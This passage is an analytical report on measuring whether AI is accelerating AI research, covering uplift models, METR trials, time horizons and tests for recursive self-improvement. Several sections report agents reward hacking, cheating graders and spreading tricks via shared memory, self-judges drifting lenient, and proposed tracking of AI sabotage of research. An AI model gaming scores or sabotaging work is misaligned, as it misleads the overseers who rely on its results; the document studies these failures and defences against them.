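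Anthropic likewise describes research taste as a human advantage for now, with people still better at picking important problems, telling reliable results from doubtful ones and giving up on approaches that won't work. People also check agents' work, but at Anthropic they can no longer keep up, and code review has become a bottleneck. Choosing among new ideas has become another, because staff working with Claude produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

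Claude also now does much of the checking. It automatically reviews proposed code changes, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. According to IT之家, monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person.

### Where the companies expect this to lead

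Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall because research judgement doesn't improve with more training, or because chips and energy run short. AI could do most of the work while people still set directions and judge results. Or AI could design its own successors, at a pace determined by computing power. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the evidence points to the second future.

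Anthropic's main argument is that major new ideas in AI are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. It concludes that even if Claude never develops good research taste, its evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person can direct far more work than before.

That conclusion goes too far, because letting every researcher direct ten times as much work is a one-off gain that raises only c in the growth model. Progress would keep accelerating only if the amount of useful work each person can direct kept rising quickly, and the code-review bottleneck suggests that this may be hard while people check the results.

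OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, it reported that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It expects overall progress to increase more slowly than its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more worried about keeping people involved in automated research than about whether companies can automate it. According to Kahn, Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

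Others expect faster change. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with the research close to fully automated by the end of that year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Sceptics have recently been too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Todd's projection assumes that the remaining tasks, which include the decisions agents currently handle worst, will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

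### Whether agents are improving their own coordination

None of these figures measures agents improving their own shared memory or coordination rules. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers have an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, including helpers that other agents start, but this count doesn't show whether the agents share anything with each other. Epoch AI's scheme would probably classify an agent's rewrite of its team's skill file as building or communicating, the same categories as ordinary code or a status update.

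Some of the reported work could improve a group's harness. Claude builds exploratory tools at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents troubleshoot internal research systems so well that one team stopped holding its help sessions. Having one agent review another's code is a coordination rule, but neither company reports that agents devised such a rule, revised it after seeing the results, or became better at revising it. In Anthropic's April research project, people assigned the research directions.

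Several of the most striking gains came with new models. Anthropic's figures rose from threefold to 52-fold and from 51% to 64%, in each case between one Claude model and a later one, so these gains are mainly evidence of better models. Unlike the experiments on self-editing agents, neither comparison held the model fixed while agents changed their notes, tools or rules.

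## How to separate AI's contribution from growth in computing power

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic had far more chips and money than a year earlier, better models, and probably more staff and better training data. Any of these could have sped up its research even if no agent had become better at making improvements.

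### What else is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks how fast the industry's computing power is rising:

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train frontier language models | 5 times, since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times, since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times, since 2023 |

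An individual company's computing power can grow faster than the chip supply. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times as much as in all of 2023. If its spending grew fourfold a year and each dollar also bought 49% more performance each year, Anthropic's computing power would be growing about sixfold a year. This can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that the top companies still use only part of the world's AI chips, and that once they use most of them, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more.

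New training methods can also change the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster than before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Agents can have done little to cause this speedup, since Claude Code did not come out until February 2025, yet it was about as large as the one METR has now measured at Anthropic.

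A jump in one company's scores may also come from an unusually large training run or from catching up with competitors. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that the jump with Claude Mythos Preview might reflect such a run, and that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing the size of its runs that quickly. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to the website Globaia, METR considers the lower figure more accurate if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and was catching up, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

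Researchers usually estimate software progress by calculating how much models improved because of added computing power and attributing the remainder to software. Epoch AI warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions can alter the results by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the remainder may come from better data, or from a few methods that help only in large training runs. To estimate how much AI agents contributed to software progress, researchers have to divide this uncertain remainder further.

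### From eight times the code to an uplift of 2.8

Another approach is to start with something people can count and work out what it implies. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa did this with the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. He assumed that research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking, running experiments and writing:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

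Here β is the share of research time that went to coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output rises by

U = M^β

If half of the time is spent on coding, β is 0.5 and the researcher uplift, U, is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. A researcher might be unable to use more code without more time to think, or might be able to replace careful thinking with lots of quick experiments. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, like the one used earlier for labour and computing. Here a higher σ means that code can more easily replace a researcher's other work. The uplift becomes

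U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but the rise in code limits what it can be, because

M = g × (share of time spent coding now / share before)

Setting M to 8 and β to 0.5 gives these results:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
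| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. When σ is 0.5, extra code adds little by itself, so researchers move their time to other work. To write eight times as much code in the little coding time they have left, they would need AI to make coding more than 23 times faster, which would free up a lot of time for the rest of their research. When σ is 2, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour produces the same amount of code.

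Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because Anthropic's researchers would then spend less than 17% of their time coding. The rise would be impossible at σ = 0, where every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding were instant, people could only double that other work, so the amount of code could at most double.

The effects offset each other this well only because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4, where a small change in σ has almost no effect on the estimate. Anthropic's securities filing gives a newer figure, with code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. This figure is much less useful for estimating the effect on research because the result depends heavily on σ. With M = 45, the simple formula gives an uplift of 6.7, but the general one gives 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and 12.2 when σ is 2. The estimate of 3.7 would also require coding to have become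 about 550 times faster per hour.

Even at M = 8, the estimate depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people he asked considered reasonable. The uplift would be 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Anthropic could settle this fairly easily by publishing how its researchers spent their time before they had coding agents.

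### When more code is worth less

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than writing code that controls an expensive training run. Kwa modelled this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the high-stakes speedup is only the cube root of the low-stakes one. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold total implies that low-stakes coding became 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, and the uplift falls to 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the time splits that Kwa considers plausible.

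Verbose code is a bigger problem for the estimate. In the simple formula with β at 0.5, an uplift of 2 requires a fourfold rise in useful code. If AI took twice as many lines as people to get the same result, Anthropic's eightfold rise would be only just enough. The best evidence on this comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which ten developers worked both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

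Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two, because of when the rise happened. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of this later rise should reflect more work. The argument is weaker if researchers have stopped reading the code, because they would then have little reason to keep it short.

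Even concise code may not be worth much. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If people do a task only because AI makes it 25 times faster, work that would take an hour by hand should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of ordinary work. But if a large part of the new code is worth that little, the line count greatly overstates the useful output.

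All these models assume that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances their research. People may instead write more code because writing it with AI is fun or their employer encourages it. On the other hand, Kwa's main estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's overall guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Both views are compatible with the published data, so the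 eightfold figure alone can't show that the uplift exceeds 2.

### Splitting a gain between researchers and chips

An uplift of 2.83 does not make research 2.83 times faster, because experiments also need chips. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, suggests this formula for the pace of research:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa also notes that computing power is tripling every year. Tripling it with no uplift makes research 1.64 times as fast. If both happen, research becomes 1.77 × 1.64, or about 2.90, times as fast.

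If we credit each cause with the speed it adds, its share depends on which cause comes first. If the uplift comes first, it raises the speed from 1 to 1.77, which is 41% of the total increase. If the chips come first, the uplift raises the speed from 1.64 to 2.90, which is 66%. Comparing logarithms avoids this problem because the logarithms of factors that multiply can be added. The uplift's share is then 54% and computing's is 46%, whatever the order.

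Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and also considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. The choice matters a great deal:

| Exponents (labour, computing) | Speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Speedup from tripled computing | Both together | Uplift's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.07 | 1.39 | 2.88 | 69% |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.77 | 1.64 | 2.90 | 54% |
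| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.37 | 2.16 | 2.95 | 29% |

The total is almost the same in every row because labour and computing have grown by similar factors. A company whose research was going 2.9 times as fast could not tell from that number whether AI's share was closer to 30% or 70%. To estimate the exponents, it would have to change one input while holding the other fixed, for example by giving some research teams more chips but the same agents.

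The comparison also has to cover the same period for computing and code. Computing triples in one year, but most of the eightfold rise in code, measured against 2021–2024, took place over about a year and a half. Computing would have grown about 5.2-fold in that time, which lowers the uplift's share from 54% to 44% with the same exponents.

The 1.77-fold speedup applies only to research into better methods, but models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Greenblatt thinks better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress. If so, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The difference between research speed and overall progress also explains most of the disagreement over how much uplift would double the pace. Kwa calculates that research doubles in speed at an uplift of 3.5, while Greenblatt calculates that overall progress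 doubles in speed at about 5.3.

A threshold based on AI's contribution can miss a large change in total research effort. In an example from Kwa, computing grows eightfold over two years while the uplift reaches 3.52. Research effort would then be 5.1 times as large, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a doubling. The 5.1 matters more for judging how much time people have to respond to new capabilities, while the doubling matters more for judging whether AI is improving itself.

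Even that smaller number credits AI with some of the effect of growth in computing power. Companies used several times as much computing power each year to train the agents behind the uplift of 2.83, and code per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the baseline in the quarter when Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic. If Anthropic had stopped buying chips in 2024, its agents would be weaker today and the uplift would be smaller. The formula also can't separate the effects of better notes, tools or coordination rules from those of better models, because they all changed at the same time.

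### How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI

Steady growth in computing power is already part of the earlier trend. If training runs used five times as much computing power each year both before and after October 2025, that growth can't explain why progress sped up then. Some other input must have started growing faster, or people must have begun to use computing power better.

Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, and that causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. The estimate of 1.9 is itself uncertain and can range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending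 on how one analyses the benchmarks.

But training runs use only part of a company's computing. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing used for experiments probably grew faster too. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas and code, each researcher can make good use of more chips, so the company has a strong incentive to increase research computing in proportion. If it did, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect under Greenblatt's formula, and computing for 45%. AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from 80% to 44%, and AI alone would make progress about 1.4 times as fast.

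The correction is sensible, but it depends on how many chips Anthropic moved to research. The company may have increased research computing by less than Tadepalli assumes, because chips are expensive and it also needs them for training and for paying customers. In that case, AI's share would be between 44% and 80%. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented estimates of how leading developers divide their computing between research, training and serving users. Such estimates would help settle the question if they become accurate enough from month to month.

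The 80% and the 44% could also both be right. If Anthropic moved chips into experiments only because its agents had become so productive, neither gain would have happened without the agents, and both should be credited to AI. But if regulators had capped research computing, only the smaller gain would have remained. Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for such limits. The 44% is also the better guide to what a self-improving group of agents could do with a fixed number of chips.

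### Measuring uplift in a randomised trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because both groups work in the same months and have access to the same chips. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025, with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

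That result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used much weaker tools. It still shows that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect, which is a reason to be careful with the surveys at AI companies.

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both results are compatible with no effect, and METR concluded that the trial was no longer a reliable measure of AI's effect on these developers.

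The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 18 hours each and the other two to two hours each. AI saves 26% of the total time, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

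METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from taking part. Some developers abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Task times also became unreliable because people started other work while their agents were running. METR thinks these problems made the measured speedup too small, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, though the trial can't show how much more.

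METR has suggested several ways to fix the method. Shorter and better-paid trials would make people more willing to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing which ones to submit, although the tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each person to use AI for every task or for none, but many keen AI users would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect an effect of the same size.

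For now, surveys provide some of the missing evidence. In METR's survey from spring 2026, the median respondent reported that AI made their work three times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. With one version of the question, the median estimate of value rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The trend is plausible, but there is good reason not to treat these answers as measurements. Respondents remember a 30% gain in value in the spring of 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove that the survey is wrong.

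Trials and surveys like these measure researcher uplift, not the research speedup, and a trial of one person's tasks can't measure a gain that builds up across a team.

### What longer tasks can show

METR also measures AI agents' 50% time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

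METR (2026) found that the longest horizon it measured doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 (95% interval of 104 to 158 days), or about sevenfold growth a year. Part of the difference may come from the test, because METR changed some of the tasks between the two estimates and the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

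Doubling every 129 days is very fast but still steady exponential growth. Only a shrinking doubling time would be evidence of acceleration, and it could have any of the causes already described. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the horizon to October 2024, again close to the arrival of reasoning models. The computing power used for training kept growing at about the same rate over this period, so it doesn't explain the change. Better training methods might, and they could come from people, agents or both.

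A doubled horizon also doesn't mean twice as much research. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. It will succeed half the time on tasks of about 6.6 hours. If the chance falls to 5%, the horizon rises to about 13.5 hours. The agent is more reliable, which may be very valuable, but it won't necessarily have twice as many good ideas or design better experiments.

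The measure is also least reliable for the newest models. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, had a horizon of roughly 17 hours. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. Reward hacking adds to the problem. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

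The tasks are also cleaner than most research, with complete instructions and a score that a program can calculate. The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when a program checks it. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may therefore fail at two days of ordinary research.

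METR's time horizon also doesn't measure how well agents work together. METR runs each attempt independently, so an agent can't use what other agents learned on earlier tasks, and it picks whichever harness suits the model. If a team doubled its output by keeping better notes, its time horizon would not change. A new model running alone could double the horizon without any improvement in how agents work together.

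## What evidence of recursive improvement would look like

To find out whether a team of agents has become better at improving itself, researchers have to separate the effect of its improver from everything else that could raise its score. Five increasingly strict tests do this, and each rules out an explanation that the weaker ones leave open.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test compares the team with the same number of agents working separately on the same total budget. Jha and colleagues measured the social advantage this way. If the team does better, more attempts can't be the only reason. But the result doesn't show that the team has become better at improving itself, because a good sharing rule written by people would produce the same lead.

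A stronger test is to run two copies of the ten agents and freeze the improver in one. Both copies go on tuning programs and revising their notes, tools and rules. The first copy always decides on revisions by the original vote, while the second may replace the vote with something better. If the first copy keeps up, a fixed improver can explain the whole rise. If it falls behind, the second copy probably has a better improver, but by then the two copies also differ in other ways. After five revisions, for example, the second copy has better notes, which might make its sixth revision easier however it decides.

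Swapping improvers removes that difference, because the original and the current improver each revise a copy of the same team. Tan and colleagues found that the revised improver did better in such a swap, while the ignition test on AIDE² found almost no difference between the two improvers. Repeating the swap with several teams helps, since an improver that has spent months on one team may be adapted to that team's quirks and be no better than the old one at improving any other.

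A swap can show that the improver got better without showing why. To test whether coordination caused the gain, researchers also need to restore the original shared memory or coordination rules and see whether the gain disappears. If they restore them for the whole team and the score stays high, the gain came from something else, such as a new model. Restoring them only for the improver shows whether its lead depended on the changes. Restoring the old version of a file is a fairer test than deleting the file, because the agents' tools may crash without it, making it look more valuable than it was.

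The strictest test tracks the cost of each further gain over many generations, with the same model throughout. If every new 10% cut in training time costs less than the one before, improvement is accelerating. The cost has to include changes that the team tried and rejected. Suppose each candidate change costs $100, and the number rejected for each one accepted rises from five to twenty. An accepted change then costs $2,100 instead of $600, but someone who counted only the accepted candidates would still put the cost at $100.

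### Four teams with the same rise in score

Suppose a team raises its score on held-out tasks from 50 to 60 over five revisions. The table uses invented numbers to show how the five tests could turn out under four explanations for the gain. The team's budget doubled in the first column and stayed the same in the others.

| Test (illustrative numbers) | More compute | Better sharing | Better improver | Accelerating improvement |
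|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of agents working apart on the same budget | 60 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Score if the improver stays frozen from the start | 60 | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| Points from the next revision, by the original and the current improver | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Score with the team's original memory and rules restored | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Points from the next three revisions, at equal cost | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 6 |

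The last two teams both gain three points from one more revision, so researchers who stopped there couldn't tell them apart. MetaRSI-v1 fits the third column because its improver got better while its gains shrank.

### Why three runs a side are too few

In the table, the current improver adds two points more than the original one. Suppose that difference is real, and that separate runs of the same improver vary with a standard deviation of three points. With three runs a side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

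3 × √(2/3) ≈ 2.4 points

The noise is therefore larger than the real two-point advantage. At the usual 5% level, two averages of three runs would have to be about 6.8 points apart to differ significantly. Researchers would detect the advantage only about one time in ten, and the worse improver would have the higher average about one time in five. Any significant result in favour of the better improver would exaggerate its advantage more than threefold.

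Researchers would need about 37 runs for each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two weeks per run, which is what the Darwin Gödel Machine needed on SWE-bench, those 74 runs would take nearly three years if done one after another. If the true difference were only one point, they would need about 140 runs for each improver. Pairing runs so that both improvers get the same starting team and tasks helps a lot when much of the noise comes from either of these. If pairing cut the standard deviation of the difference within a pair from 4.2 points to 2, ten pairs would be enough to detect the larger difference.

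Researchers can also overcount their evidence. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Five searches in which the practice task got steadily harder led to an average score of 0.365 on a held-out jumping task, compared with 0.306 for five ordinary searches. Each search had six trials, for a total of 30 per group. If all 30 were independent, the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, which usually counts as significant. But trials from the same search all test what that search produced, so they may not be independent. If they always gave the same score, each group would have only five independent observations, and the gap would be less than one standard error.

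The true figure is somewhere in between. All five of the new searches produced a robot that jumped, as did three of the five ordinary ones. If the two methods were equally good, eight successes in ten searches would include all five of the new ones about 22% of the time. A hundred agents that share one memory can also provide too few independent results, because a single early discovery can affect them all.

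### Gains that aren't real

A team could pass all five tests without doing better work if the score can be cheated. Suppose one agent finds a way to cheat and saves it to the shared memory. The other agents copy it, so the team beats agents working apart, who would each have to find the trick alone. The gain disappears when researchers restore the old memory. If the current improver has become better at finding such tricks, it also wins the swap.

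*An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* reports that some agents cheated when asked to build other agents in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Each agent had a deadline and access to a scoring service, and had to program another agent that would do well on held-out tasks. Most fell short. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that cheating becomes more common and more ingenious as models get stronger, and that a weak judge produces "a confidently worse system that scores higher".

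A real gain can also be too narrow to matter. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) uses five successive levels of tests to measure how far a gain extends beyond the conditions in which the system improved. Existing methods gave inconsistent results across the levels. A team whose gains disappear a few levels up has adapted to its practice tasks and may have no advantage when it starts to revise itself for new work.

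Choosing the best of many versions produces false gains too. If a team tries 20 useless changes and each score has a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring one will look about 5.6 points better than it is. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes this error, as long as nobody uses the second score to choose another winner.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a more thorough defence against cheating. Before a task can enter this benchmark, agents try to break its grader instead of solving the problem, and the developers fix any weakness the agents find. The grader must mark a submission that changes nothing as invalid. During scoring, only the submitted work enters a clean environment, where a hidden test grades it. A model also checks the records of trial attempts for rule-breaking. These checks catch only the tricks that somebody thinks to try,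 so graders will have to keep improving if a team keeps getting better at cheating.

### When the system revises its own judge

A fixed test also stops being useful once agents pass all of it. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, Alex Iacob compares the test to a ceiling on how much an agent can improve. One remedy is to let the system improve its judge along with its agents, but a rising score may then mean only that the judge has become more lenient.

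This has gone wrong in some systems. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, reports that Meta-Rewarding, a method in which a model also judges its own judgements, drifted towards high scores. EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981, learned to falsely credit rules with other rules' discoveries.

Suppose a judge passes 50% of a team's work in March, and a revised judge passes 70% in April. If the revised judge also passes 70% of the March work, the work hasn't improved by the revised judge's standards. This comparison doesn't show which judge was right, so researchers also need a standard that the system can't change.

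The Red Queen Gödel Machine divides its search into periods, and during each period one frozen judge scores all the agents' work. The system also develops rival judges and tests them on examples whose answers come from outside the system, such as people's decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the frozen judge only if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so it never compares scores from two different judges.

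Let Q be a judge's true accuracy on the outside examples. If the system's estimate of Q is never wrong by more than η, then

Q(new judge) ≥ Q(old judge) − 2η

With an η of two points, a judge that is right 80% of the time can only be replaced by one that is right at least 76% of the time. In the worst case, five replacements in a row could lower accuracy by 20 points. Using more examples makes η smaller, and testing every judge on the full set removes this kind of error. The system can still inherit any mistakes or biases in the examples.

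Letting the judge change seemed to help. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the best agent from the search with changing judges passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed judges. The two searches did about equally well at the same token use. After that, the search with fixed judges found no better agents, while the other search kept improving.

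The results for writing scientific papers show why the choice of judge matters. The new system's writer and the comparison writer used nearly the same number of tokens, but a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new writer's papers and 21.8% of the comparison writer's. Individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the new writer's papers ranged from 2% to 81%. One of the four reviewers came from the new system. Without it, the rates are 42% and about 26%, so the new writer still leads, but no human reviewer read the papers.

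An AI reviewer from the comparison system also favoured AI-written papers, accepting them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. It was slightly less accurate than the biased reviewer, so researchers who looked only at accuracy would have kept the biased one.

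A better judge is part of a better improver, but the main experiments compared whole searches and did not test different improvers from the same starting point. They do show how a system can revise its judge and still track its own progress, which any long test of recursion will need.

### Benchmarks of AI research

RSI Bench, from the company Scale AI, tests whether agents can do the research that a self-improving system would need. Its 45 tasks cover ten areas, from choosing training data to building better evaluators. The agent starts with working code and gets up to 12 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip, or the equivalent. The score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

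score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the starting code solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4 over all the tasks, with three attempts at each. No model averaged more than 6.2 on pretraining tasks. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

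These scores are easy to misread. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型要实现自我改进* (2026), described the top result as a performance improvement of about a third. On the task that starts at 11%, closing 29.7% of the gap would raise the result to about 37%, more than three times the baseline.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". RSI Bench can't establish this, though it may be right. In each attempt, the agent improves code that people supplied, and the result never becomes part of the agent. So neither a high nor a low score shows whether an agent can improve itself or is getting better at revising its own harness. The benchmark does measure skills that a company-wide loop would probably need, and it could serve as the held-out test after a swap of improvers.

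OpenAI's own RSI Index, which measures how well a model can take part in AI research, has the same limitation. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, but that OpenAI has not published the full tasks or how it weights them.

*RSI-Env* (2026) comes closer to testing recursion because a system with an updated model and harness takes over the next round of research. Some of its settings give the system an open-ended goal and no benchmark score to aim for. An earlier benchmark, RSI-Forge, keeps the same model and harness across three sessions and passes code and notes from one to the next. It can show whether saved work helps later sessions, but not whether the system has produced a better improver.

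### Evidence from inside a company

A company could check whether it progresses faster than growth in its computing power and staff would predict. At the start of the year, it would publish a forecast based on planned growth in both, then compare it with the result. If the forecast was a 1.5-fold rise in the pace of progress and the pace doubled, something else sped up progress by a factor of about 1.33. This is weak evidence of recursion, because new training methods and better data would have the same effect. The pace is also hard to measure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier rate but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

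A randomised trial of shared memory would be much more informative. Every research team would keep the same agents and budget. Agents in a random half of the teams would read and write a memory shared across that half, while the rest could use only their own team's notes. METR's trials had difficulty because developers refused to work without AI, but nobody would have to do so in this trial. The company could also give teams access to the shared memory in a random order, so that every team eventually gets it.

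The statistical power of such a trial depends on the number of teams, not the number of agents. If output varies between teams with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a trial with 20 teams in each group would reliably detect only gains of about 27% or more. Comparing each team with its own earlier output would help detect smaller gains. Teams without the memory might also find substitutes, such as asking colleagues what their agents had learned. OpenAI saw similar substitution with computing power when it restricted work on its Astra models in August. The chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the decline by moving work to other models.

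One trial like this would test only whether sharing helps. To look for recursion, the company would have to repeat the trial as agents revise the memory and the rules for using it. A steady 20% advantage would suggest a one-off gain. If the advantage grew from quarter to quarter with the same model, the company would have good reason to pay for a swap of improvers.

Public reporting could help settle some existing disputes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One uses software to record how researchers spend their time, which would help replace Kwa's guess about the share spent on coding. Another tracks how companies divide their computing between activities, and Tadepalli's disagreement with METR depends on that division. Others cover defects in AI-written work, attempts by AI systems to sabotage research, and how much AI influences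 major decisions.

Chan and colleagues also propose trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams. None of the 14 measures tracks whether agents revise their own memory or rules, or whether those revisions get better. Companies could add such a measure fairly easily by logging each change agents make to shared files, along with its cost and its effect on performance in a held-out test.

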